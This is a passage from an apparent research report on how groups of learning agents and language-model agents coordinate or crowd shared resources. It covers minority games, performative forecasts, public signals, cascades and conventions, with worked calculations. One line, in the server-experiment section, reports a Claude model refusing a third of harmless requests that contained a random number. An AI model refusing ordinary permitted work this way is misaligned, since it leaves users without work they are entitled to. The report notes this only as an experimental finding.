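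Amir and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. Suppose that a task's score rises when the same total effort is divided more unequally among the agents, and that the team reward rises with every task score. Then specialists earn more than identical agents, unless the best plan for identical agents is to put all their effort into one task. If a task's score never rises when effort is divided more unequally, specialising brings no gain.

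They confirmed the predictions by training agents in simple games, then in simulations of navigation, tag and football. They also ran an algorithm that adjusted the reward to maximise the advantage of separate networks, and it arrived at the kind of reward the theory predicts. The theory compares the best possible teams, so it doesn't guarantee that learning will find the right division of labour.

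Specialists don't necessarily need separate networks either. When Amir and colleagues let agents that shared one network sense each other, separate networks no longer had an advantage. A shared network can send the agent on the left to the left-hand task and the agent on the right to the other. But these roles depend on accurate observations, and Bettini and colleagues cite earlier work in which parameter sharing was brittle when observations were noisy.

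Specialising also removes backups. In the first row of the table, if one agent fails, a pair of specialists earns nothing because one task gets no effort, while a pair that splits its effort still earns 0.5. If each agent independently fails in a share p of trials, the average rewards are

specialists: (1 − p)²

agents that split their effort: 0.5 × (1 − p²)

Specialists earn more on average when p is below one third (this report's calculation). Splitting effort is better if the designer mainly wants to avoid complete failure. With p at 5%, specialists earn nothing in about 10% of trials, compared with 0.25% for agents that split their effort. A team with a specialist in every role therefore needs spare agents or a way to reassign roles.

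### Language models with different personas

A group of agents built on one language model resembles a team with a shared network. Developers can make the agents differ by giving each its own prompt. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether this helps groups of ten agents built on GPT-4.1. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

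Identical behaviour is a handicap in this game. In an example added for this report, the target is 55 and all ten agents guess 5, so the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can reach 55 only if some agents respond differently from the rest.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the control, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Personas made the agents' behaviour more distinct, and the instruction increased this effect. Only the groups with the instruction settled into predictable joint behaviour.

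Yet the share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The extra instruction may have improved success indirectly by making the agents' behaviour more complementary, but this effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Prompts can clearly change how a group behaves, but this experiment is weak evidence that they make the group more successful.

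Randomness may also have helped. In 7,150 earlier trials without personas, raising the model's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, perhaps because it stopped the agents from all making the same correction. Each additional agent reduced the odds by about 8%.

Riedl repeated the main experiment with four other models. Three of them succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, but the smallest rarely escaped the cycle of guessing too high and then too low. Agents built on Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do. All these results come from one game that requires agents to differ. Personas also don't change the underlying model, so any faults the agents share because of it remain.

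### When models learn from each other

Differences between models can also affect what they learn over time. If developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, errors can build up and rare information can disappear, which researchers call model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tests whether several different models resist model collapse better than one.

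The experimenters divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training on its share, each model wrote new text. The experimenters pooled and shuffled this new text, divided it equally again and trained the models on it, for ten rounds in total. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted unseen human-written text.

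The single model was best at first because it learned from the whole collection, but it deteriorated quickly. The sixteen models, each trained on only about 50,000 words and word fragments, started badly and then improved. The best number of models therefore depends on how long the process runs. With one family of models, a single model had the best average performance when the process ran for up to three rounds, and four models had the best average over all ten. When Hodel and West used a larger model, with 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, the best number over ten rounds rose to 16.

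Part of this benefit may come from reduced training rather than from diversity. With more models, each one trains on less text, which does less harm once the text is poor. Hodel and West argue that exchanging text also matters, because a model learns more from another model's text than from its own. In their follow-up tests, the amount of text per model couldn't fully explain the results.

Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with human text in each round improved performance but barely changed the best number of models. These models are all tiny by current standards, and a model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily act well alongside others. For example, when agents compete for limited capacity, a greater variety of models can make overload worse.

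## Shared forecasts when agents compete for capacity

A road, a charging station or a server can handle only so many users at once, so an option that looks good to everyone soon becomes overcrowded. Agents that compete for such a resource need to make different choices. A shared forecast can prevent them from doing so, because agents that receive the same forecast may all respond in the same way.

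### A forecast that defeats itself

The economist Brian Arthur described this problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Moro's *The Minority Game* gives a general version. Every week, N people decide whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if attendance stays below a certain share of N. They can't consult each other, and they know only past attendance.

Suppose 100 people are each deciding whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only with fewer than 60 people. If everyone believes a forecast that 30 will come, all 100 go, and if everyone believes a forecast of 90, nobody goes. Any forecast that everyone believes and acts on will be wrong, so attendance can stay near the limit only if people's expectations differ.

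In Arthur's simulations, each person had several rules for predicting attendance from past figures and used the one with the best record so far. Attendance kept fluctuating around the limit. Everyone had the same information, but people made different decisions because they used different rules.

The minority game is a simpler version. In each round, an odd number of agents choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each agent remembers which side won in the last m rounds. It has at least two strategies, each a table that lists a choice for every possible history of m rounds, and it uses the one that would have done best so far.

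The results depend on the number of possible histories, 2^m, divided by the number of agents. When this ratio is very small, the sizes of the two sides vary much more than they would if agents chose sides by tossing coins, and the losing side often has far more than half the agents. When the ratio is about one half, the sizes vary less than with coin tosses. When it is very large, the agents do about as well as they would by tossing coins.

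For 301 agents, a memory of two rounds gives a ratio of 0.01, and a memory of seven rounds gives 0.43. A memory of two rounds allows only 16 strategies, which means that many agents must share strategies and will often move together (these figures were calculated for this report). Learning from shared information can therefore make a group do better or worse than chance, depending on how varied the agents' responses are.

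### One source, different instructions

Suppose ten agents each choose between two services, A and B, and each service has room for five. If X agents choose A, the number that get a place is

10 − |X − 5|

The result depends on how the agents choose (the averages are this report's own calculations):

| How the agents choose | Average number that get a place |
|---|---|
| All ten follow a forecast that A has room | 5 |
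| Five follow the forecast and five toss a fair coin | 7.5 |
| All ten toss a fair coin | 8.77 |
| Five receive an instruction to use A, and five to use B | 10 |

The forecast was correct when the agents received it, since A had room. But they all acted on it at once, so there wasn't room for half of them.

In the last row, a single source guides all ten agents without crowding. An agent sent to A is sure of a place there, but if it went to B instead, it would be one of six agents competing for five places, so it does best to follow the instruction. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. A source picks a combination of actions, possibly at random, and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Sending all ten agents to A would not qualify, because each agent would have only a one in two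 chance of a place there and could be sure of one at B.

A traffic light works similarly, showing green to one road and red to the other. *Prediction-aware Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) extends the concept to changing conditions, so that the right combination of actions can depend on, for example, the weather.

### When a new route slows everyone down

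Accurate information can also make a whole group worse off. *Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) mentions the informational Braess paradox, in which people who learn about more options can end up with higher costs.

An example constructed for this report shows how this can happen. Forty drivers travel to the same town by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every driver on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. With 20 drivers on each route, everyone needs 65 minutes. A shortcut that takes no time connects the two narrow roads, but nobody knows about it.

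The first driver to discover the shortcut uses both narrow roads and needs only 41 minutes. If k drivers know about it and the rest split evenly, the informed drivers need 40 + k minutes and the others need 65 + k/2. Once more than 25 drivers know, even the informed ones are slower than they were before anyone knew. If all 40 know, everyone needs 80 minutes. No driver can gain by going back to an old route, which would now take 85 minutes.

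What agents believe about each other's information can also affect crowding. Alpay and Sarıoğlu distinguish between telling some agents privately, telling everyone publicly, and telling a group whose members are connected, such as the users of one platform. In their model, agents prefer options that they think few others know about, so two announcements that reach exactly the same agents can lead to different amounts of crowding. This result depends on the assumed preference, and experiments would need to test whether real agents behave this way.

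### Forecasts that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. A set of forecasts is performatively stable if no forecaster could reduce its error by changing its forecast, given the outcomes that the current forecasts produce. A set is performatively optimal if no other set would have a smaller total error on the outcomes it would itself produce. Stable and optimal sets can differ because a forecast can reduce error by making people easier to predict. Both definitions concern accuracy, so a stable forecast may still describe a bad outcome, such as a road that is always congested.

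Stable forecasts may exist without forecasters ever reaching them. In a simple model added here, n apps forecast the number of free places in a car park. Without the apps, a places would be free. For each free place that an app predicts, its users take b places, so

free places = a − b × sum of all forecasts

After seeing the result, each app corrects its forecast:

new forecast = old forecast + η × (free places − old forecast)

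Here η is the learning rate. The forecasts are stable when each equals a/(1 + nb). If they all differ from this value by the same amount, each update multiplies the error by

1 − η(1 + nb)

When η and b are both 0.5, the multiplier is −0.75 for five apps, −1 for six and −1.25 for seven. The minus sign means every correction overshoots. With five apps the forecasts settle, with six they swing back and forth forever, and with seven the errors keep growing. With seven apps and a = 90, the stable forecast is 20. If all seven start at 21, their next forecasts are 18.75 and 21.56, and the swings keep widening.

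Each update multiplies the differences between the apps' forecasts by 1 − η, however many apps there are. Here, that halves the differences each time. The seven forecasts therefore move closer together while their common error grows, so starting with varied forecasts doesn't help.

Stability depends more on the apps' total influence, nb, than on the number of apps. If a new app only took users from existing ones, total influence would stay the same and the system would be no less stable.

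Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove similar results for forecasters that each learn a weighted combination of several variables. The outcome moves against the forecasts, as in the car park. In their model, the stable forecasts are also the optimal ones, and under some technical conditions the forecasters reach them if their learning rates are small enough. But whatever fixed learning rate the forecasters share, the system can be chaotic once their total influence exceeds some level, even with only two variables. Some pairs of starting points then lead to forecasts that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again.

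In one of Piliouras and Yu's simulations, the learning rate was 0.05, the total influence was 14, and the forecasts moved chaotically. By this report's calculation, forecasts near the stable forecast in that example start to move away from it once total influence exceeds about 8.5. As in the car park model, whether they move away depends on the product of the learning rate and one plus the total influence. Errors in the car park model grow without limit, but the weights in Piliouras and Yu's model must stay between 0 and 1, so the forecasts keep moving within that range.

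The proof of chaos assumes that all forecasters start with the same weights. It shows that cautious learning can't guarantee stability at every level of forecaster influence, but it doesn't show how often real forecasters have enough influence to cause chaos.

### A warning that emptied the better road

Language models can respond to a forecast by reasoning about what others will do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with groups of 50 agents built on one small GPT model. Every day, each agent chose one of two identical roads. A road's travel time was 20 minutes, plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it. Travel time averages 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 60.8 minutes if each agent chooses by an independent coin toss.

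The experimenters compared four daily messages, with ten groups for each:

| Message to every agent | Typical average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same name, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

Without a message, the agents knew only their own recent travel times. Nearly all of them switched roads every day, so the congestion moved from one road to the other. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the same road. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes but would have needed only 26 if it alone had switched. Few switched, and all ten groups were still stuck after 100 days.

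The warning that drivers would switch to the emptier road stopped them from switching. It might have been accurate for agents given only the road's name, but it didn't account for how agents would respond to the warning itself. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the average only from 95 minutes to 86.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents received yesterday's travel times, the typical average travel time was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of agents that saw the travel times chose the previously emptier road, compared with about 4% of warned agents. If these rates held, warning 30% of the group would split it almost evenly between the two roads.

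The effect depends on who receives the message. Two other model families also became less likely to take the recommended road, but they didn't settle on the other one. Groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split with or without the warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, so an average for the whole group would not show that the agents bore most of the delay.

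### Servers with unused capacity

Agents can also waste capacity when the information they share is correct and contains nothing about other agents. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job to finish before a deadline and could choose between two simulated servers. Server A, which had failed and recovered, could process six jobs per round, and server B could process two. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable.

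Shared information helped agents discover the recovery. In one version of the experiment, agents built on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74% of deadlines when they couldn't see how many requests had succeeded at each server in the previous round, and 20% when they could.

The same figures slowed agents down when neither server had failed. In all 12 groups of 16 agents built on GPT-6 Luna, every agent first chose server A, which rejected ten of them. Those ten then switched to server B, and the eight that still had no result returned to A. The jobs finished sooner when the agents couldn't see the figures.

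A further test isolated the last decision. Nine agents had one round left, and each saw a record showing that server A had just completed a job. The servers could finish eight jobs if the agents divided themselves well. If each agent chose A independently with the best possible probability, 0.74, the servers would finish 7.40 jobs on average.

None of the five models tested reached that level. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their valid requests to A and finished about six jobs. An agent choosing A then had a two in three chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, favouring the smaller server, and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

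Every model also fell short of 7.40 without the record of A's success, so the record didn't create the problem. Sharing it raised Sol's average from 2.12 jobs to 6.00. The agents needed both the record and a way to respond to it differently from one another.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt, with no instructions for using it. Either the whole group saw the same number or each agent saw a different one:

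| Average jobs finished | No number | Same number for the group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

This comparison is strong evidence that sharing itself causes the loss in these two models. The two conditions with numbers used the same prompts equally often and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. Sol chose A about as often in both, 160 times out of 216 when groups shared a number and 158 times when they didn't, but the agents in each group divided themselves better between the servers when their numbers differed.

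The method doesn't work for every model. Haiku didn't use the numbers, Luna hardly used them, and in a separate test Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing didn't reduce crowding overall either.

Crowding causes losses only when demand exceeds what the chosen server can process in time. Luna and Haiku lost nothing by all choosing A when there were six jobs instead of nine, or when there was one more round before the deadline. The main test allowed no second attempt, so its losses are larger than they would be in a system where agents have time to retry.

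### Why different models may still overload a resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether using different models reduces the crowding that identical responses can cause. The experiment used seven agents built on small, older language models with up to 410 million parameters. In each round, an agent either requested one unit of a resource or held back. The resource could serve between one and six agents, and any further request overloaded it.

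Each model saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A program turned this prediction into q, the chance that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then made a request with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

where p is its disposition. An agent with p equal to 1 follows its forecast, and one with p equal to 0 does the opposite. In some versions, agents could adjust their dispositions as they learned, and in one version they also formed groups with similar agents.

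When capacity was below about half the number of agents, diverse learners overloaded the resource more often than agents deciding by independent coin tosses. At higher capacities, the diverse learners almost never overloaded it, and did so less often than the coin-tossing agents. When the resource had room for only one agent, the version with groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Some agents benefited, because an agent that held back earned a point whenever the others overloaded the resource.

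The reversal probably has a simpler cause than diversity. The agents' dispositions started evenly spread from 0 to 1. If their forecasts are similar, the formula then gives an average request probability of one half, whatever the forecasts are. Johnson does report an average of three to four requests in the version with groups, even when capacity was higher. His coin tossers, by contrast, made requests with a probability equal to capacity divided by seven, so their average demand matched the capacity. Replacing the diverse learners with fair coins gives almost the same pattern (this report's calculation):

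| Capacity | Overload with coins matched to capacity | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that decide by flipping a fair coin also do worse when capacity is below half the number of agents and better when it is above half, even though they don't learn and are all alike. They do better at high capacity because they make few requests. With room for six, they leave two or three places unused on average.

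The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of diversity. The best performers under scarcity had a request rate the experimenter had set to match the capacity, and identical agents that learned did worst. Among the agents that learned, diversity reduced overload.

The results still count against diversity as a general solution. Different responses can make total demand steadier from round to round, but they don't necessarily bring its average within capacity. If seven agents together made three requests every round, they would always overload a resource that can serve only one. Bettini and colleagues' method of setting behavioural diversity, described in the previous section, would have the same limitation here.

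Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging stations. This advice relies on each car deciding at random whether to request a charge. Someone must set the probability of a request to two in seven, and change it whenever the number of cars or stations changes.

Larger models also overload shared resources. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with three or four agents built on commercial models and gave them different personalities. The larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin weighted to match capacity, they would have overloaded it in 26% to 31% of rounds.

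Mori and Johnson caution that the comparison between model sizes wasn't fully controlled. The coins are also a demanding standard, because they benefit the system as a whole, while each agent was instructed to maximise its own score. If all the agents chose at random, with probabilities that none could improve on alone, they would overload the resource in 50% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 57% with four agents and two places (this report's calculation). The smaller models' results are about what these incentives would produce, and only the larger models did clearly worse than that.

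### When a common prediction helps

A shared prediction is less risky when it concerns something the agents don't control. Capitaine and colleagues study agents whose costs depend on a changing state of nature, such as road conditions. Each agent predicts the state, chooses an action and then observes the actual state. It keeps a separate record for each state, so what it learns about icy roads doesn't interfere with what it has learned about dry ones.

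They measure regret, which is how much more an agent pays than it would have paid by using the best fixed choice for each state. If the number of wrong predictions stays limited, they prove that average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With separate predictions, their proof requires the number of rounds to be at least of the order of

(number of agents)² × largest number of wrong predictions by any agent

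For ten agents that each make up to 20 wrong predictions, the guarantee requires on the order of 2,000 rounds. If all the agents use one prediction model, the same guarantee holds without this minimum. Capitaine and colleagues explain that a common prediction implicitly coordinates the agents' policies. The result doesn't prove that sharing a model lowers regret.

Sharing a forecast is safer in this setting for two reasons. The agents' choices can make a prediction of an empty road wrong, but not a prediction of ice. Each agent also learns its own response, so agents with the same prediction can still take different routes. Agents couldn't change Server A's recovery either, but many of them responded to it identically and crowded the server. Designers who share a forecast therefore need to check both whether agents can change what it predicts and whether they will respond to it in the same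 way.

### Ways to spread demand

Smaller updates can prevent agents from overreacting. In the car park model, reducing η from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the multiplier for seven apps from −1.25 to −0.125, so their errors quickly disappear. Up to 13 apps can settle at this lower η, but a single app takes longer to correct its errors. In the road experiment, one group without messages split 48 to 2, and in such situations nearly all of the agents on the crowded road tended to switch. If only half of the 48 had switched, the split would have been 24 to 26.

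Staggered timing lets each agent respond to what others have just done. If the apps in the car park update one at a time, and each sees the effect of the previous update, any number of them can settle as long as η(1 + b) is below 2, as it is when η and b are both 0.5 (this report's calculation). Engineers similarly add random delays, known as jitter, before programs retry a failed request. Staggering gives much less protection if the information is out of date, because agents that act at different times may still be responding to the same old report.

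Individual instructions work without waiting for feedback, but only if agents follow them. In the server experiment, each agent received a private random number and an instruction to use B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. They sometimes finished fewer than eight because the number of agents sent to B varied by chance. When the instruction applied only to agents with numbers below 0.22 and the others could choose freely, Haiku still improved, but Luna's average fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because too many of the others also chose B.

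A coordinator that assigned seven agents to A and two to B would finish eight jobs every time. It would need up-to-date information, because if it relied on the old report that A was unavailable, it would use only B and finish two jobs. Assigning the less attractive options at random or in turn would prevent the same agents from always getting them.

Forecasters can also account for how users respond to their forecasts. In the car park, an app with the values of a, b and n can calculate the stable forecast of 20 directly. If the apps have only a rough estimate of how strongly users respond, they can divide each full correction by their estimate of 1 + nb. Their errors then shrink as long as the estimate is more than half the true value (this report's calculation). The estimate has to cover users' response to the whole message, including any warning in it.

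In the El Farol example, no public forecast works if everyone responds to it in the same way, so the forecaster has to tell different people different things. If 59 of the 100 people hear that the bar will have room and the others hear that it will be full, the bar stays below its limit and the 59 have a pleasant evening.

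## Shared signals when agents want to match each other

Agents that compete for capacity can make a forecast wrong by all following it. When agents instead gain by acting alike, each has a reason to follow a shared signal even while doubting it, because the others will probably follow it too. The group then stays coordinated, but an error in the signal misleads every member at once.

### Why agents lean on what everyone sees

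Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of agents that each choose a number. Each agent wants its number to be close to the true state of the world, which nobody knows, and close to the numbers that the others choose. Analysts who forecast inflation are in this position if their employers reward accuracy but dislike forecasts that stand apart. An agent's best choice is

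choice = (1 − r) × its estimate of the truth + r × its estimate of the average choice

where r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the motive to match. Each agent has two pieces of evidence: a public signal that everyone sees and a private signal that only it sees. Their precisions, α for the public signal and β for the private one, are 1 divided by the variance of each signal's error.

Suppose the two signals are equally precise. An agent's best estimate of the truth then gives each a weight of one half. To predict the others' average estimate, the agent reasons that they have all seen the public signal, while the errors in their private signals cancel out and leave the truth, which it has to estimate from its own two signals. Its prediction therefore gives the public signal a weight of three quarters. If it predicts what the others predict about each other, the weight is seven eighths.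 Each further step halves the weight left for private evidence, and the later steps count for more when r is higher. In equilibrium,

weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − r))

With α and β both equal to 1, the formula gives these results (the last two columns are this report's own calculations):

| Matching motive r | Weight on the public signal | Variance of the average choice's error | Correlation between two agents' errors |
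|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

As r rises from 0 to 0.8, the variance of a single agent's error increases from 0.50 to 0.72, while the variance of the group's average error nearly triples. An engineer who tested agents one at a time would see only the smaller increase.

Each agent responds correctly to what the others do, but the group still loses because matching has no value for the group as a whole in Morris and Shin's model. They assume that whatever one agent gains by being closer to the others, the rest lose.

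Robots that carry a beam together benefit from moving alike. Suppose each agent's loss is 1 − r times its squared distance from the truth plus r times its squared distance from the other agents' choices, and all the agents are trained on the team's average payoff. At r = 0.8, the best weight on the public signal is then 0.90, compared with the 0.83 that agents would choose if each maximized its own payoff (a derivation added here). Training on a shared reward therefore makes the agents rely more on the public signal. This is the right policy while the signal is as accurate as it was in training, but it leaves the team vulnerable if the signal gets worse.

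### When better public information does harm

Morris and Shin's best-known result is that a more precise public signal can make a group worse off. When the public signal improves slightly, agents rely on it more and on their private evidence less, even though the private evidence may still be more accurate. Many readers took this as an argument against openness by central banks.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model actually favours openness except in very special circumstances. Morris and Shin's payoffs show how special they are. In equilibrium, an agent's average squared distance from the truth is

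(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))²

More public precision increases this distance only if r is above one half and

β/α > 1 / ((1 − r)(2r − 1))

The right-hand side is smallest at r = 3/4, where it equals 8. Making public information more precise therefore does harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information.

Suppose r is 3/4 and private precision is 16. Without a public signal, the average squared distance is 0.0625. A public signal with a precision of 2 raises it to 0.083. Increasing public precision further reduces the distance, but the group remains worse off than with no public signal until public precision reaches 8, half the private precision (this report's calculation). When the two are equally precise, the group is always better off with the public signal, as Svensson also points out.

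In their reply to Svensson, Morris, Shin and Tong welcomed his comment for opening a debate about the size of the effect. James and Lawler (2007) changed the model so that the central bank also acts directly on the economy, and found that the bank should then never disclose its information. The case for disclosure therefore depends on whether the holder of the information can act on it without announcing it.

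Whether a public signal helps also depends on what the designer wants to get right. Svensson's argument concerns how far each agent is from the truth. But if a thousand heaters each estimate how much power to draw, the grid operator may care only about the total. With private signals alone, the heaters' independent errors would largely cancel, and the total would be nearly right. A public signal makes each heater more accurate but adds a shared error that doesn't cancel.

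### Cascades that start early and break easily

Agents can lose private information even when they don't want to match each other. One way is through an information cascade, which the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. In a cascade, agents choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Morris and Shin note that valuable private information is lost both in cascades and when agents want to match, though by very different mechanisms.

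Suppose agents take turns choosing between suppliers A and B, one of which is better, and each can see the earlier choices. Each also runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, and follows its own test if the evidence is evenly balanced. The first agent follows its test. If the first two agents both choose A, the third knows that both their tests favoured A. It then chooses A even if its own test favours B, because the evidence still favours A by two tests to one. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position.

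By this report's calculation, a cascade has begun in 58% of cases after two agents, 93% after six and 99% after ten. About 16% of cascades settle on the worse supplier, however many agents join them. If a hundred agents pooled their test results instead, the majority result would almost never be wrong.

Even when a thousand agents have joined a cascade towards A, their choices reflect only two more tests for A than for B. If someone publishes one new test that favours B, A's lead in the public evidence falls to one test. The next agent whose own test favours B has equal evidence for both options, so it acts on its own test instead of following the others. Engineers can prevent such cascades by having agents share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

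### A run on a fund

In a financial run, investors have a strong reason to do what the others do. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper, tests how learning agents and language models behave in one. A fund has 50 shares. Each of 30 agents holds one and can redeem it now for a payment of 1 or wait. To pay those who redeem, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, which falls on those who wait. The return on waiting also depends on the state of the economy, a number θ between 0 and 1.

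Suppose the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1. At θ = 0.6, waiting pays 1.20 if everyone waits, but only 0.79 if the other 29 agents redeem. Everyone waiting and everyone redeeming are both equilibria whenever θ is between 0.50 and about 0.76 (calculated from the paper's formulas).

Q-learning agents that all saw θ settled on one outcome for each value of θ. They made the risk-dominant choice, which is the better reply when the others are equally likely to redeem or wait. They therefore redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 (this report's calculation). Between 0.50 and 0.56, they all redeemed, although they would all have earned more if they had all waited.

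A second fund had the same average return but paid all or nothing, like a bond that may default. Agents redeemed from it over a much wider range of θ, including values at which waiting was better on average whatever the others did. A single Q-learner with no other investors behaved similarly, so the risk of a run can't be the main reason for the extra redemptions.

A likely explanation is that unlucky results discourage further trials. At θ = 0.6, a lone agent's correct estimate for waiting is 1.2. With the experiment's learning rate, two defaults in a row lower that estimate to 0.97 (this report's calculation). Redeeming then looks better, and the agent learns more about waiting only when it explores. Thirty agents with the same learning rule can all do this, producing what looks like a panic without reacting to each other.

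When each agent received its own private, slightly inaccurate reading of θ, the agents no longer all acted the same way at intermediate values of θ. But more of them redeemed overall, so the private information did not make the fund safer.

The language models were GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, two small, older OpenAI models. The type of fund didn't affect their behaviour. When early sales cost the fund little, o3-mini agents without memory nearly all redeemed if θ was below about 0.51 and nearly all waited if it was slightly higher. This is close to the best possible outcome, but it also means a small error in a shared report of θ could change the whole group's decision.

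Anand and colleagues attribute the differences between the two kinds of agent to how the agents make decisions. But their prompts gave the language models the payoff formula, while the Q-learners had to discover the payoffs by trial and error, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of better information.

### Conventions in groups of language models

Trained partners form conventions during training, but language models can also form them while they interact, without any change to the models. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). Two agents, picked at random from a group, each choose one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and nobody asks the group as a whole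 to agree.

Flint and colleagues tested four models with eleven pairs of words, using the same model for every agent in a group. To simulate very large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then sampled the agents' choices from these probabilities.

Groups often chose a different word from the one their members preferred at the start. Some groups strengthened an initial preference, some developed a preference that their members had lacked, and some settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. With the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but groups built on Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while groups built on GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his". The group's outcome depends on how agents respond to matches and mismatches as well as on their first choices, which they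 make with an empty memory.

Group size can reverse the result. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Early luck has a large effect in small groups but averages out in large ones, where the starting point lies in the basin of attraction of one word. Large groups that reached agreement therefore settled on the same word every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a small pilot may be a poor guide to a large deployment. The words were chosen because they are prone to bias, and the game has no other content, so the results don't show how often such reversals occur in practical tasks.

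*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that after a group has settled on a convention, a committed minority that always uses an alternative word can overturn it.

A simple model, made for this report, illustrates the tipping point. In a large group, each ordinary agent uses whichever word most of its last five partners used. If 15% of the group always uses the alternative, only about 6% of the ordinary agents use it at any time, and the convention survives. If 17% always uses it, the few ordinary agents that switch lead others to switch, and eventually almost everyone does. The threshold would be different for real language models, which don't follow a strict majority rule, but the model shows why a convention can withstand a growing minority with little visible change and then collapse. A cascade is much easier to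 break, because its followers gain nothing from agreeing with each other and a little new evidence is enough to change their choices.

### How a description can decide whether agents align

Language-model agents act on a text description of the world, and software usually fixes how that description presents the facts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested whether the presentation affects how a group behaves in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*. Seventeen agents each had a position on a circle. At every step, each agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, stay or move back. The agents had no goal, no memory and no instruction to align, and they did not learn, so the experiment measured how the models tended to respond, not whether they could coordinate.

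The software described the positions in one of three ways: as a summary of six numbers, or as a histogram, which gives the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle, labelled by either its centre or its boundaries. Each combination of model, description and step size ran from the same six starting arrangements. The table shows how many of the six groups ended up closely aligned:

| | Six-number summary | Histogram with centres | Histogram with boundaries |
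|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, smaller steps | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT, larger steps | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, smaller steps | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude, larger steps | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The description determined the outcome, and the two models needed opposite descriptions to align. A designer therefore can't pick a single format that produces alignment in general.

The six-number summary leaves out details that the histograms contain, so the difference could come from the information or its presentation. To separate the two, Ezaki and colleagues showed GPT the same fixed arrangements in different forms. Switching between the two histograms, which contain the same information, shifted 29% of the probability from some actions to others, compared with 9% when they repeated the same measurement. Adding irrelevant text to an unchanged summary shifted 41%. Presentation alone therefore affects single responses. These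 tests used fixed arrangements, so it is unknown whether presentation alone can also create or destroy alignment in a group.

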